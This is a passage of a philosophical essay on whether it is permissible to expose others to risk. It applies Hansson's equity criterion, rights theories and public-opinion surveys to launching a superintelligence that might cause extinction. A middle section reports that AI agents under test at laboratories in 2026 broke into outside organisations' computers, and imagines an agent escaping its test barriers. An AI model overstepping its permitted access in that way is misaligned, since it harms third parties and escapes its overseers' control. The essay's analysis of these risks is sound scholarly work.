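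Consent may still matter despite this overlap. A climbing accident usually kills a few people who chose to climb, while a reactor accident could kill thousands who had no say in building the reactor. Someone who cared only about the size of disasters would therefore rank many familiar hazards in much the same order as someone who cared only about consent. Advanced AI would be near the extreme on almost every attribute in the dread group, so these studies give good reason to expect people to fear it, but they don't show which attribute would cause the fear.

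The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg made the broader criticism that the impressive predictions come from averaging people's ratings of each hazard, which removes most of the differences between individuals. When he looked at individual ratings, the attributes explained only a modest part of the variation in how risky people thought things were. Suppose half of a group dreads nuclear power and the other half doesn't, but everyone considers it equally risky. Nuclear power could still score higher than bicycles on both average dread and average risk, even though knowing whether a particular person dreads it would tell us nothing about how risky she thinks it is.

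Sjöberg's criticism weakens the claim that a short list of attributes explains how people judge risk, but it does not imply that they judge risk only by the number of deaths. Philipp Brauner and his co-authors, who studied attitudes to AI, cite Sjöberg's work on nuclear waste as evidence that attitudes and moral values shape lay people's perception of risk more than knowledge and reasoning do.

### Surveys about AI

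*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest recent attempts to apply psychologists' methods for studying risk perception to AI. Brauner and colleagues surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. They wrote 71 short descriptions of what AI might do, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat", and each participant rated a random 15 for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit.

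These four ratings do not cover voluntariness, control or fairness, although the method comes from research that measured voluntariness and control from the start. The two groups disagreed about AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions, which might reflect a concern about who has authority over people's lives. But the ratings cannot confirm this, since participants may have expected AI to make such decisions badly.

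Brauner and colleagues review earlier research that offers more direct hints. One study found that people trust AI more in personal lifestyle applications than when companies or governments use it. In interviews from 2024 with 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts, both groups worried that companies develop AI for profit and that it might worsen inequality. They also strongly supported human oversight in areas such as health care. These findings suggest that people consider control and fairness when they think about AI. The interviews were too few to show how common such views are, and none of this work concerned consent to a risk of human extinction.

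Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, came closer to asking who should decide. They surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts and asked them, "In your opinion, who should manage risks from advanced AI?" More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. Only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies, and voters were warier of national governments than experts were. The Transformative Futures Institute, a non-profit research organisation where several of the authors work, paid for the study.

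Another question was "In your opinion, what should we do about risks from advanced AI?" The choices were to pause, slow, maintain or accelerate AI progress. Voters were much more likely than experts to favour slowing down. But they also thought the dangers were more likely and more harmful, which could explain their caution even if they weren't concerned about consent. The voter sample was small enough that even perfect random sampling would leave a margin of error of about five percentage points. The expert results may be even less representative, since the researchers emailed 8,000 authors of machine learning papers and only 120 agreed to take part.

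The question about who should manage the risks assumes that somebody will take them. The study compared companies, governments and international institutions, but did not include a question about whether the public should vote on taking the risk. A voter might choose an international body because it represents more of the people exposed, a reason connected with consent, but she might equally choose it because she thinks it is more competent or because she distrusts the companies.

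### Polls by campaign groups

Organisations that want stricter regulation have also commissioned surveys. A sponsor chooses which questions to ask and which results to emphasise, though this does not make a poll wrong. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) work partly for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public behind rules that reduce AI risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports their June 2025 survey of representative samples of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment, and only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average.

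The authors suggest that people who feel the economy and its institutions already work against them see AI as part of the same unfair system. This is the strongest hint in these polls that fairness shapes attitudes to AI, and it resembles Hansson's example of the polluting plant and its neighbours. But it is an interpretation. The survey found that poorer people worry more, and their reasons could include a greater fear of losing their jobs as well as a belief that the distribution is unjust.

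Trippenbach and colleagues also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about human extinction had the least, in every demographic group. Their explanation is that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to dangers outside their experience. This shows that extinction is a weak campaign theme, but not that people would accept the risk. In the polls they cite, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

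In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed that preventing extinction by AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, commissioned the poll. Kestin and Soares (2026) cite the figure in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, and they put the same statement to people attending a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, gave the talk. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after it, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards. They had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, so their answers are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

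People can agree that a risk deserves priority while holding almost any view about consent. Someone who wants governments to work hard on making AI safe, but would let a company launch it once the odds were good enough, would agree with the statement. So would someone who thinks no company may take the risk without permission, however good the odds. These two people would disagree about the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban until there is strong public support, but none of these polls asked about that condition.

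### Separating consent from the size of the disaster

None of these researchers varied consent while holding the chance of catastrophe constant. A survey experiment could do so by having every participant read about the same superintelligence, with the same benefits and the same 1% chance of killing everyone. Some participants, chosen at random, would read that a company alone had decided to launch it, and the others that most of the world's adults had approved the launch in a vote. If the second group found the launch more acceptable, that would be evidence that people care about collective consent apart from the number of expected deaths.

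Other versions could vary who benefits, or whether those who voted against the launch could avoid the danger. The researchers could also describe a smaller disaster, to see whether people care less about consent when fewer lives are at stake. Asking participants how they would vote would be just as useful. People who would have voted yes may not mind that nobody asked them, while people who would have voted no may object strongly to being outvoted, and averaging the two groups would hide this disagreement.

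Such an experiment would need careful wording, because a small change in a question can greatly change the answers. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which people who estimated the death rate from influenza directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others were told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many die. Their answers implied only 6 deaths per 100,000, lower by a factor of more than 60.

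Participants would also have to believe the stated 1%. They might assume that a launch approved by voters would be safer than a secret one, and their answers would then measure trust as well as consent. The researchers also could not let participants supply their own probabilities, because these can shift quickly. At the Harvard event, which lasted about an hour, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and none lowered it. The average rise among the 15 was 12 percentage points.

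## Is there a right not to be put at risk?

Surveys can show how many people resent a risk that nobody asked them about, but not whether the resentment is justified. Many philosophers think it is, because they believe people have a right not to be put in danger by others.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The chamber is empty, and the neighbour never finds out. The neighbour is unharmed, but most people would say that the man wronged his neighbour. Smith points out that no amount of amusement could justify the act, that a bystander could have used force to stop it, and that a court could fairly punish it. Philosophers commonly take these features as signs that someone has infringed a right.

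An expected-value analyst would also condemn the act, since a one-in-six chance of death far outweighs a moment's fun. But if enough spectators enjoyed the game, the analyst would have to conclude that their combined pleasure outweighed the danger. A believer in rights thinks the number of spectators makes no difference.

### Nozick on boundaries

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, pictured a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without her consent. A risky act might not cross it, so Nozick asked how likely a crossing must be for the act to violate someone's rights. He saw no principled way for a theory of natural rights to set that threshold.

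One option is to allow risky acts and make people pay for any damage. Nozick worried about the fear this would cause. If anyone may break your arm as long as he pays for it, you will live in dread, and nobody will compensate you for that dread if your arm is never broken. The other option is to ban every act that might cross a boundary, which would rule out most of ordinary life. Stockholm University's project description *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights* finds neither option entirely satisfactory.

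Nozick also asked what we owe to people we forbid from doing something risky. His example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. Driving is an important part of most people's lives, and this driver might never have had an accident. Those who stop him become safer by putting him at a disadvantage, so Nozick thought they must compensate him, for instance by helping with the cost of other transport. They would owe the roulette player nothing, because stopping him causes no comparable disadvantage. A company forbidden to launch a superintelligence is more like the roulette player in this respect, since launching one is not an ordinary activity. A ban on everyday uses of AI would be closer to the driver's case.

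### Risks that never turn into harm

The roulette player's neighbour slept throughout, so it is not obvious what he lost. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, explains the legal philosopher Stephen Perry's argument that a risk is not itself a harm. Suppose that a quarter of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work become seriously ill because they have a trait that makes them vulnerable. Each man either has the trait or lacks it, so the 25% figure describes the group and adds nothing to any one man's condition. Similarly, an AI model's training may already have settled whether it would turn on people, in which case a 10% estimate would measure only our ignorance.

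Perry still thinks that imposing a risk can be wrong, because people also have an interest in the security of their basic interests. Others think that being put at risk is itself a loss. Claire Finkelstein holds that exposure to risk lowers a person's welfare, while John Oberdiek holds that it reduces her options and therefore her autonomy.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work on rights shaped much of this debate, rejected a general right against risk. *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) reports two of her reasons. First, a driver passing a house may impose a one-in-ten-million risk of death on the woman inside, and it seems odd to say that he has infringed her rights. Second, people who infringe a right usually owe something for it, yet hardly anyone thinks that a driver owes money to a woman he put at risk but didn't harm.

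McCarthy accepts the conclusion that seems odd, that the driver infringes the woman's right, but he thinks people may sometimes infringe rights. A man who will die unless he takes a little medicine belonging to a neighbour who is away may take it, but he owes her for it afterwards, which suggests that he infringed a right of hers even though he did nothing wrong. McCarthy borrows from Thomson the rule that an infringement is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right's holder. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a one-unit harm that is sure to happen.

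On this view, luck has no effect on whether an act was permissible. McCarthy gives up the separate right not to be harmed, because he treats knowingly harming someone as imposing a risk of harm with a probability of one. On the opposite view, an act's actual consequences determine whether it was permissible, so Hansson's engineer would have acted permissibly because the unsafe bridge held. McCarthy reports that Thomson did not endorse this view but found it very hard to refute.

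### The paralysis problem

An absolute right against being put at risk would forbid nearly every ordinary act, which is known as the paralysis problem. In Smith's example, a man who puts bread in his toaster imposes a risk of perhaps one in billions that a fire will kill his neighbour. Requiring permission would not solve the problem, because any neighbour could then stop him from using the toaster. Steigleder adds that people who impose risks also have rights, including a right to act freely within certain limits, and that a ban on all risks would infringe these rights.

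McCarthy avoids paralysis by requiring larger benefits to justify larger risks. Very small risks need very little justification, so the pleasure of a country drive is enough. Smith objects that a right means very little if a wish for toast instead of bread can override it.

A second difficulty is that two acts can carry the same risk and benefit, yet most people would allow only one of them. Suppose a man enjoys a Sunday drive that imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on a woman who lives near the road. He would get the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on her with a million-chamber gun, but most people would allow only the drive. McCarthy suggests that the difference lies in the man's intentions, because he means to impose a risk when he plays roulette but only foresees one when he drives.

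Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken. Someone offers him toast if he will play the game on his neighbour, with a very small chance of harming her. Smith argues that although the man only wants the toast, his act is hardly better than if he had wanted to endanger her. AI developers do not intend to kill anyone, so if intentions made the difference, they could defend themselves by saying that they only foresaw the danger. If Smith is right, this defence is weak, and they have to justify the risk by the size of the benefits.

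### Where to draw the line

The obvious fix is to limit the right to risks above some threshold. This would be convenient for regulators, but nobody has found a principled way to set the threshold. In *Precaution, threshold risk and public deliberation*, Holm examines an attempt by the bioethicists Wareham and Nardini to separate negligible from non-negligible risks, and says that a sound method would be very significant.

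Smith shows that problems remain even if we set a threshold, say one in 500,000, above which imposing a risk of death infringes a right. A man picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers at random and fires it at his neighbour. Only one of the revolvers is loaded, with a single bullet. The risk is one in 600,000, so he infringes no right, although a bystander would surely still be justified in stopping him.

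Risks that fall on many people cause a further problem, which McCarthy and Smith both discuss. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he pours it into a river, a million people face a one-in-a-million chance each. With a threshold between the two figures, only dumping it in the pond infringes a right. But if the risks are independent, the chance that the river harms at least one person is

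1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%, which Smith gives as 64%. A theory that prefers the river seems to have gone wrong.

Risks also add up over time, so if a threshold applies to each act separately, a person can stay below it every time and still expose others to a large total risk. The "Faust parameter" shows how this could happen with AI. Aaronson's figure of up to 2%, given in 2023, was the risk he would accept for a single bargain in which humanity would get answers to its greatest questions. He separately estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and at least as high a chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity.

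If each of the 35 releases in Häggström's warning carried the full 2%, the chance of surviving them all would be

0.98^35 ≈ 0.49

or about 49%. At 10% a release, it drops below half after only seven. To keep the total over 35 releases at 2%, each would have to carry a risk of no more than about one in 1,700.

The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the risks are independent. Suppose the only danger were a flaw shared by all 35 models, with a 2% chance of existing and certain to show itself at the first release. Then the total risk would be 2%, and surviving the first release would mean the other models were safe. But later models are likely to be more capable, so the risk could also grow. Either way, a threshold has to cover the whole series, and this is difficult because several competing companies may be responsible for the series, and each could truthfully say that its own release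 stayed under the limit.

### Paying for the risk

Another way to avoid paralysis is to allow people to impose risks as long as they pay compensation. McCarthy compares two rules. Under direct payment, everyone exposed receives money for the risk itself, such as ten dollars for a one-in-ten chance of losing a hundred. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, only those who are harmed receive money, but they are compensated in full. He argues that the two rules compensate people equally well if payment is guaranteed. The Natural Lottery Rule is far cheaper to run, because a one-in-ten-thousand risk leads to payment in only one case in ten thousand. It also doesn't require anyone to know the probability, and it answers Thomson's objection about the driver, because he owes nothing unless he hits someone.

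The lottery works well for dented cars and broken legs. When someone dies, the money can go only to their family, and after human extinction nobody would be left to pay it, receive it or enforce the debt. A guarantee that nobody could honour is worth nothing beforehand, so the rule leaves the risk of extinction uncompensated. This matters even on the view that people may generally cross others' boundaries if they pay compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* observes that, on such a view, suppressing a dangerous act is permissible only if due compensation would be impossible or severely difficult. Extinction plainly meets that condition. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* includes a proposal that imposing a risk is wrong if the harm exceeds what anyone could realistically repair.

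People could still be paid directly while they are alive. If a year of life is worth $250,000, Jones's figure for the United States, and people have 40 years left, as Bostrom assumes, a life is worth $10 million. Compensation for a one-in-a-million risk would then cost $10 a person, or $80 billion for everyone alive. For a 10% risk, it would cost $1 million a person, or $8,000 trillion in total, dozens of times what the world produces in a year. The price would be lower in poorer countries, and some people would refuse any sum for a 10% chance of dying. Direct payment also requires a risk estimate that everyone can trust, and nobody has one for AI. Endörfer explains that in contractualism, which asks whether anyone affected could reasonably reject the principle behind an act, compensation is mainly a compromise between banning beneficial activities and simply allowing them.

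### Smith's appeal to what normally happens

Smith thinks the trouble comes from measuring risk only by probability. If the roulette player kills his neighbour, nobody needs to ask how it could have happened, even if he chose from 100,000 revolvers, because the bullet had to be somewhere. If a man starts a fire while making toast and it kills his neighbour, we want to know about the wiring, why the fire spread and why he raised no alarm. Smith calls the first death a normal outcome of the act and the second an abnormal one. A normal outcome in this sense can be very improbable, as a particular set of winning lottery numbers is, but it needs no special explanation.

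To make this exact, Smith ranks possible situations by how normal they are, with the most normal at zero. The abnormality of a harm is the number of ranks between the most normal situations in which someone performs the act and the most normal ones in which the act causes the harm. The abnormality is zero for roulette, however many revolvers there are, and high for toast. Smith proposes that people have a right against an act if the abnormality of its harming them is below some threshold.

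Smith's account distinguishes roulette from toast without appealing to intentions. It also implies that pouring the chemical into the river infringes a million rights if each person downstream might normally drink enough of it to fall ill. But Smith considers another river with high fences and penalties for trespassing, so that any injury would need special explanation. Dumping the chemical there might infringe nobody's rights, even if the chance of harming someone is still 64%. Smith accepts this result, and suggests that people who find it intolerable should look for an objection that does not depend on individual rights.

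The account still needs a threshold, and Smith gives no figure. He acknowledges that setting it too high would bring the paralysis problem back. His ranking also has an awkward consequence for a series of AI releases. A catastrophe somewhere in the series is only as abnormal as the least abnormal catastrophe that a single release could cause. If a catastrophe would be highly abnormal for each of 35 releases, a catastrophe somewhere in the series would also be highly abnormal, even if its probability exceeded one half. Smith allows that people might also have a right against highly probable harms, which would help here if it covered the whole series.

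### One in a million and one in ten

The table applies each version of the right to the launch of an AI that might kill everyone. It assumes nobody has consented and uses Smith's illustrative threshold of one in 500,000.

| Version of the right | One-in-a-million risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute right against all risk | Wrong, but so is making toast | Wrong |
| McCarthy's right, which a large enough benefit can override | Permissible only for a very large benefit | Very probably wrong |
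| Right against risks above a threshold | Infringes no right | Infringes everyone's right |
| Right that gives way to payment in advance | About $10 a person | About $1 million a person |
| Smith's right against normal harms | Depends on whether extinction would need special explanation | The same, unless a probability threshold is added |

A threshold of risk below which no right is infringed gives the clearest answers, but some are hard to believe. It implies that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people infringes nobody's right, although the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. McCarthy would not let a man pour poison into a river just to save money, even when the expected toll is one death. He thinks that the rights of many people probably add up to a stronger objection, though he admits that philosophers have no settled theory of how. By the same reasoning, the benefits of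 the AI would have to be much greater than saving 8,000 lives, and its supporters could argue that they are.

McCarthy's theory seems to forbid the launch if the risk of death is 10%. He thinks that in normal circumstances no amount of good could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent, and a one-in-ten chance of death is surely comparable. Supporters of the launch could reply that the people at risk are also the ones who stand to gain. On Bostrom's figures, a launch with a 10% risk raises expected remaining life from 40 years to 1,260. If a benefit of that size can override the right, the rights theorist's view is close to the expected-value analyst's. To avoid this, she has to say that some risks, like those of surgery, require a person's consent even when taking them is good for her.

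The working hypothesis of the Stockholm University project is that the strength of a person's right against a risk depends on her own attitude to risk, because rights protect what matters to the people who hold them. Launching a risky AI system could then infringe a strong right of a cautious parent and a much weaker right of a dying man who wants to gamble on a cure, so no single percentage would be the right limit on acceptable risk for both of them.

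Smith's account shifts the argument from how likely a catastrophe is to how it would come about. If Soares is right that extinction is the most likely outcome, it would need no special explanation, and a launch would be like roulette. Häggström's argument about machines with the wrong goals supports the same comparison. If Xing is right that an engineered plague requires a long list of things to go exactly as planned, one would be closer to the fire caused by the toaster. Much also depends on how the act is described, a difficulty Smith recognises as unsolved. A catastrophe sounds abnormal if the act is "releasing a model that passed its safety tests", but not if it is "releasing a superintelligence whose goals nobody can check".

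None of these versions both permits the risks of ordinary life and gives a firm answer about AI at every level of risk. Hansson keeps the right against risk but holds that a large total benefit is not enough to override it, because the arrangement must benefit the person exposed.

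## When does Hansson think it is right to expose others to risk?

Hansson wants a rule that permits driving and factory work but protects people from having to bear risks purely for the benefit of others. He develops it by criticizing two simpler rules, one that weighs probable outcomes and one that gives everyone an absolute right not to be put at risk.

### The rules he rejects

Hansson tests the weighing of outcomes on a gas leak in a chemical factory. Only one repairman can stop the leak. If he goes in, he will finish the job but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion straight afterwards. If the managers release the gas outdoors, he will be safe, but each of 10,000 people nearby will face a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Sending him in means 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas means

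10,000 × 0.001 = 10

An expected-value analyst has to send the repairman in. Hansson accepts that this is also a fairly safe way to keep the actual number of deaths low. Yet he thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sending the man in may be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Many readers will think that sparing one man does not justify ten deaths, and Hansson's argument is compatible with that view. To reject the expected-value rule, which allows only one choice, he needs to claim only that a reasonable person could choose either way.

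Hansson makes a similar complaint about disasters in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk. Suppose one policy carries a one-in-1,000 chance of killing one person, and another carries a one-in-100,000 chance of killing fifty. The second policy has half the expected deaths, so an analyst who compares expected deaths must prefer it. Hansson thinks it is morally reasonable to be cautious and choose the first, to avoid any chance of fifty deaths.

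An absolute right not to be exposed to risk would forbid both of the factory managers' options and nearly everything else, which is the paralysis problem. Hansson agrees with Nozick that restricting the right to risks above a certain probability cannot solve this problem. Like Nozick, he points out that in the natural rights tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. Because that tradition sets no minimum size for certain harms, it has no obvious way to set a minimum probability for uncertain ones.

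Hansson also doesn't think that agreement alone can settle the matter, since neighbours could veto one another's cars and coal fires. Some philosophers therefore ask what people would agree to in an imaginary meeting, held before any of them knew their place in society. John Rawls thought they would choose the society whose worst position is as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the one with the highest expected value. If a fifth of the population were going to be migrant workers, each person at the meeting would assume a 20% chance of being one. Hansson doubts that such a meeting helps with real risks, because people who live near a chemical plant already know their place in society and are instead unsure what will happen at the plant.

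He therefore starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others' actions, and asks what can override it. He calls this question the exemption problem.

### From one driver to a whole society

One answer is that any greater benefit overrides a person's right not to be exposed to risk, whoever receives the benefit. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* calls this the collectivist principle and describes it as dominant in traditional risk analysis. It could allow a company to endanger a village to enrich a city. Under the opposite, individualist principle, a risk is justified only if the exposed person herself gets a greater benefit. Hansson gets no benefit from a stranger's car in Stockholm, which could run him over or harm his lungs, and the stranger gets none from his. Under this principle, each could therefore stop the other from driving, and people could stop almost all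 technology in the same way.

Hansson's solution is reciprocity. He may expose the stranger to the risks of traffic if the stranger may expose him to the same risks. Each accepts some danger in return for the freedom to drive, and Hansson supposes that everyone gains from the exchange.

The exchanges described so far involve identical risks, which is too narrow for a modern economy. Hansson describes a factory in your neighbourhood that makes a product you never buy and gives off a chemical that slightly endangers your health. A distant factory makes something you do use and endangers its own neighbours, one of whom buys the product made near you. You and that person have in effect exchanged risks, though you will never meet. Since such chains run through the whole economy, Hansson asks whether the social system for taking risks, as a whole, works to each exposed person's advantage.

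A very unequal society could pass that test. Hansson imagines one in which an upper class lives in safety and a lower class does all the dangerous work. The system greatly benefits the upper class and leaves the lower class only marginally better off than they would be outside society. Everyone still benefits, strictly speaking, so he adds a requirement of justice. Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He first published this criterion in 2003, and a year later he still called it a preliminary proposal that needed to be specified further.

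Under Hansson's criterion, whoever imposes a risk has to show why it is acceptable that one particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, should bear it, whereas an expected-value analyst has to show that the risk itself is acceptable. Hansson holds that a good enough justification overrides her right not to be exposed to risk without cancelling it. She may therefore still be owed something, such as information about the risk or an effort to reduce it.

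Hansson's book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) relaxes the criterion's demand for equity. No real society is fully equitable, so a strict reading of the older version would forbid driving everywhere and bring back the paralysis problem. Hansson now asks only for a social practice that persistently seeks justice, even if it has not yet achieved it. But he also adds two requirements. The exposed person must have in effect accepted the practice by using its advantages, and she must have as much influence over the risk as everyone in her position could have without losing the benefits that justify it. For example, residents can all have a say in the speed limit, though no single resident can ban cars.

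The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which Hansson revised in 2022, adds that such a system can be required to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. A blind man can never take his turn at driving, so on this view society owes him other ways of getting around. Nozick similarly thought that people who stop an epileptic from driving must compensate him.

### Who is exposed, who decides and who benefits

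Applying the criterion requires knowing who is affected and how. In 2007 Hansson and a colleague proposed a model that distinguishes three parties: the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it. A weekend rock climber plays all three roles, while the neighbours of a polluting plant may be exposed without sharing in the benefit or the decision. The model includes seven questions about how the roles are related, which Hansson and his colleague tried out on railway cases.

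Hansson (2018) builds a three-step procedure on these roles in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*. The analyst first sorts the people concerned into the roles. She then looks for combinations of roles that raise ethical problems, such as a decision-maker who benefits from a risk but isn't exposed to it. Finally, she weighs each person's risks against their own benefits, and examines how risks and benefits are distributed, what rights people have and who holds power over whom. Hansson intends the procedure to supplement ordinary risk analysis, which is still needed to estimate the probabilities.

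Several times in 2026, AI agents being tested at leading AI laboratories broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. In one case, agents at OpenAI hacked into another company. The laboratories did not intend this and had not asked the organisations to take part. The table applies the seven questions, slightly reworded, to these tests and to the launch of a superintelligence.

| Question | Tests that reached outside organisations | Launch of a superintelligence |
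|---|---|---|
| Do the exposed people benefit? | Only indirectly, if testing makes AI safer | Perhaps enormously |
| Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | Doubtful, since outsiders bore the damage and the laboratory gained the knowledge | Everyone shares the risk of extinction, but nobody has settled who would get the benefits |
| Could redistribution or compensation make it fairer? | Yes, because the laboratory can pay for damage | Partly, by sharing the benefits, but nobody could pay compensation after extinction |
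| Do the exposed people decide? | No | Almost none of them |
| Do they have the relevant information? | Not beforehand | Only in part, and even the developers lack reliable odds |
| Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include? | Yes, since the laboratory did not know whom its agents would reach | Yes, young children among them |
| Does the decision-maker gain from other people's exposure? | Yes | Yes, through profits and prestige |

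The laboratories could defend the tests by arguing that everybody gains when developers discover dangerous abilities before releasing a model. The organisations that the tests affected use software that criminals might attack with AI, so they may well gain from AI testing in general. But Hansson's criterion also requires equity. When companies hire security experts to try to break into their systems, the two sides agree beforehand on what the experts may touch. Testers who intrude by accident have no such agreement, and the victim gets no matching permission to experiment on the laboratory's computers. The laboratories could come closer to meeting the criterion by isolating their tests better, telling those affected promptly and paying for the damage.

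The people who make decisions about superintelligence share the danger. An OpenAI executive would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so he has a reason to be careful that someone who owns a polluting factory far from home lacks. But sharing the danger does not make him a good representative of other people, because he may be unusually willing to gamble and may expect a much larger share of the benefits.

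### Would a launch meet the conditions?

On Bostrom's numbers, even a launch with a 10% risk of extinction greatly increases life expectancy. If those numbers are right and everyone receives the new medicine, the launch is to the advantage of nearly every individual, as Hansson requires. His criterion therefore does not in itself rule out even a large risk of extinction, and anyone who thinks no benefit could justify a 10% chance of killing everybody needs a different argument.

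The condition about advantage becomes much harder to meet if the benefits don't reach everyone. Suppose, as before, that nine people in ten get no extra years. At a 10% risk, the expected life of each of them falls from 40 years to

0.9 × 40 = 36

Average expected life would still rise, but Hansson has to reject this launch because those nine would each give up four years to benefit the tenth. On his criterion, a developer who relies on figures like Bostrom's also needs a credible plan for delivering the medicine to everyone. A promise made before the launch may not be kept afterwards, especially if a few companies or governments then control the most powerful technology in the world.

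Even if everyone gained something, the arrangement might not be equitable. In Hansson's two-class society, the lower class bears most of the danger. With extinction, the danger is the same for everyone, so any inequity would have to come from the benefits and from who makes the decision. A defender of the launch could argue that almost everyone would prefer a very unequal share of an enormous gain to no gain. But the same argument applies to the marginal gain of Hansson's lower class, and he thinks they have a right to a fair share as well.

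Reciprocity is even harder to find. Drivers impose much the same risk on one another, but hardly anybody outside a few laboratories could launch a superintelligence. There is some reciprocity among the laboratories, which endanger one another, but none between them and the farmer or nurse they all endanger. Hansson does allow people to exchange different kinds of risk, and AI developers also breathe other people's exhaust fumes, but the risks are far from equal. A 10% risk is a million times as large as the one that Thomson's driver imposes on the woman whose house he passes. The nurse would have to drive past a developer's house ten times a day for about 270 years to impose that much risk in return.

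The influence condition in *The Ethics of Risk* raises a further difficulty, because people currently have less say over a launch than it requires, unless a short delay would destroy the benefits. A referendum or an elected body with the power to stop a launch would give them more influence, and the cures would still come, though somewhat later.

### Looking back at a decision

Hansson's criterion judges social arrangements, so it offers limited help to an engineer who must make a decision this week. In 2007 he proposed a method the engineer could use, called hypothetical retrospection. She imagines that one possible future has come about, looks back from it at her decision, and asks whether the decision was morally acceptable given what she knew when she made it. She judges by the values she holds now. She repeats this from other futures, looking especially for those in which each of her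 options would be hardest to defend.

Hansson gives the example of a factory owner who buys an expensive fire alarm for a building he will use only temporarily. No fire breaks out, but he can still defend the purchase, because there might have been a fire and the alarm would have saved lives. If there is a fire, he may regret not also buying a far more expensive sprinkler system. But he may have been right not to buy it, because a fire was unlikely and the cost would have made other investments impossible. Hansson therefore does not simply advise people to avoid regret. An investor who declined risky shares may also regret it when their price soars, although she chose sensibly given what she knew.

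The best choice is one that is acceptable from every imagined future. If there is no such option, the decision-maker should choose the one that is least unacceptable when judged from the future in which it looks worst. This differs from always avoiding the worst outcome, because each judgment considers how likely the various futures were when the decision was made. The factory owner can therefore defend going without sprinklers even after the factory has burned down.

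Hansson supports the method partly by pointing to how people talk after accidents. A company responsible for an accident seldom claims that it was acceptable because the programme had good results overall. The company usually admits that it should have done more, or blames somebody else. Hansson infers that an expected-value justification looks much less satisfactory once the harm has happened. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, since a company that fears lawsuits and angry customers would avoid defending an accident this way even if the defence were correct.

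He reduces the method to a rule of thumb that risk managers should make decisions they could defend even if an accident happened. The tests of 2026 show how this could work. Before testing how well an AI agent can hack, a laboratory can imagine that the agent has escaped and broken into a stranger's computers. The laboratory's managers would have to explain why the barriers weren't stronger. Saying they hadn't expected the agent to be so capable would be a poor excuse if the purpose of the test was to find out how capable it was.

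Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection can handle extinction, even though nobody would be left to look back, because someone alive today does the looking back in imagination. For futures in which the decision-maker is no longer there, he suggests imagining an evaluator who shares her moral standards. She could also imagine a moment shortly before extinction, when the outcome is certain but people are still alive to ask her why she took the risk.

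An engineer who imagines explaining a collapsed bridge has a selfish reason to take the exercise seriously, because investigators may one day question her. The developers of a superintelligence could never face an inquiry into human extinction. Some pressure could still come from inquiries into smaller disasters or narrow escapes, and from regulators making developers defend their reasoning in public before a launch.

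Launching and waiting could each turn out to be hard to defend. If a launch kills everyone, the developers will have taken the risk without permission from most of the victims. If they wait, someone will die of a disease that a superintelligence might have cured, and her family can fairly ask whether the delay was necessary. Hansson's rule requires us to compare how bad the two defences are, but it doesn't include a scale for doing so. People who think the lack of permission is a serious wrong will find the launch harder to defend, but those who count the 170,000 people who die each day may conclude the opposite.

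Uncertainty about the odds complicates the comparison. Hansson holds that uncertainty generally gives people more moral freedom. A man who knows which of two plays his wife would prefer should probably buy her a ticket for that one, but if he has little idea, he may pick the one he likes better. A developer might similarly argue that nobody can show launching is wrong, because nobody knows the risk from AI. But estimates of the benefits are just as uncertain, which weakens the case for launching too. The developer would also be using this freedom to expose other people to a possible catastrophe, which is very different from choosing a play.

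### Advantage compared with what?

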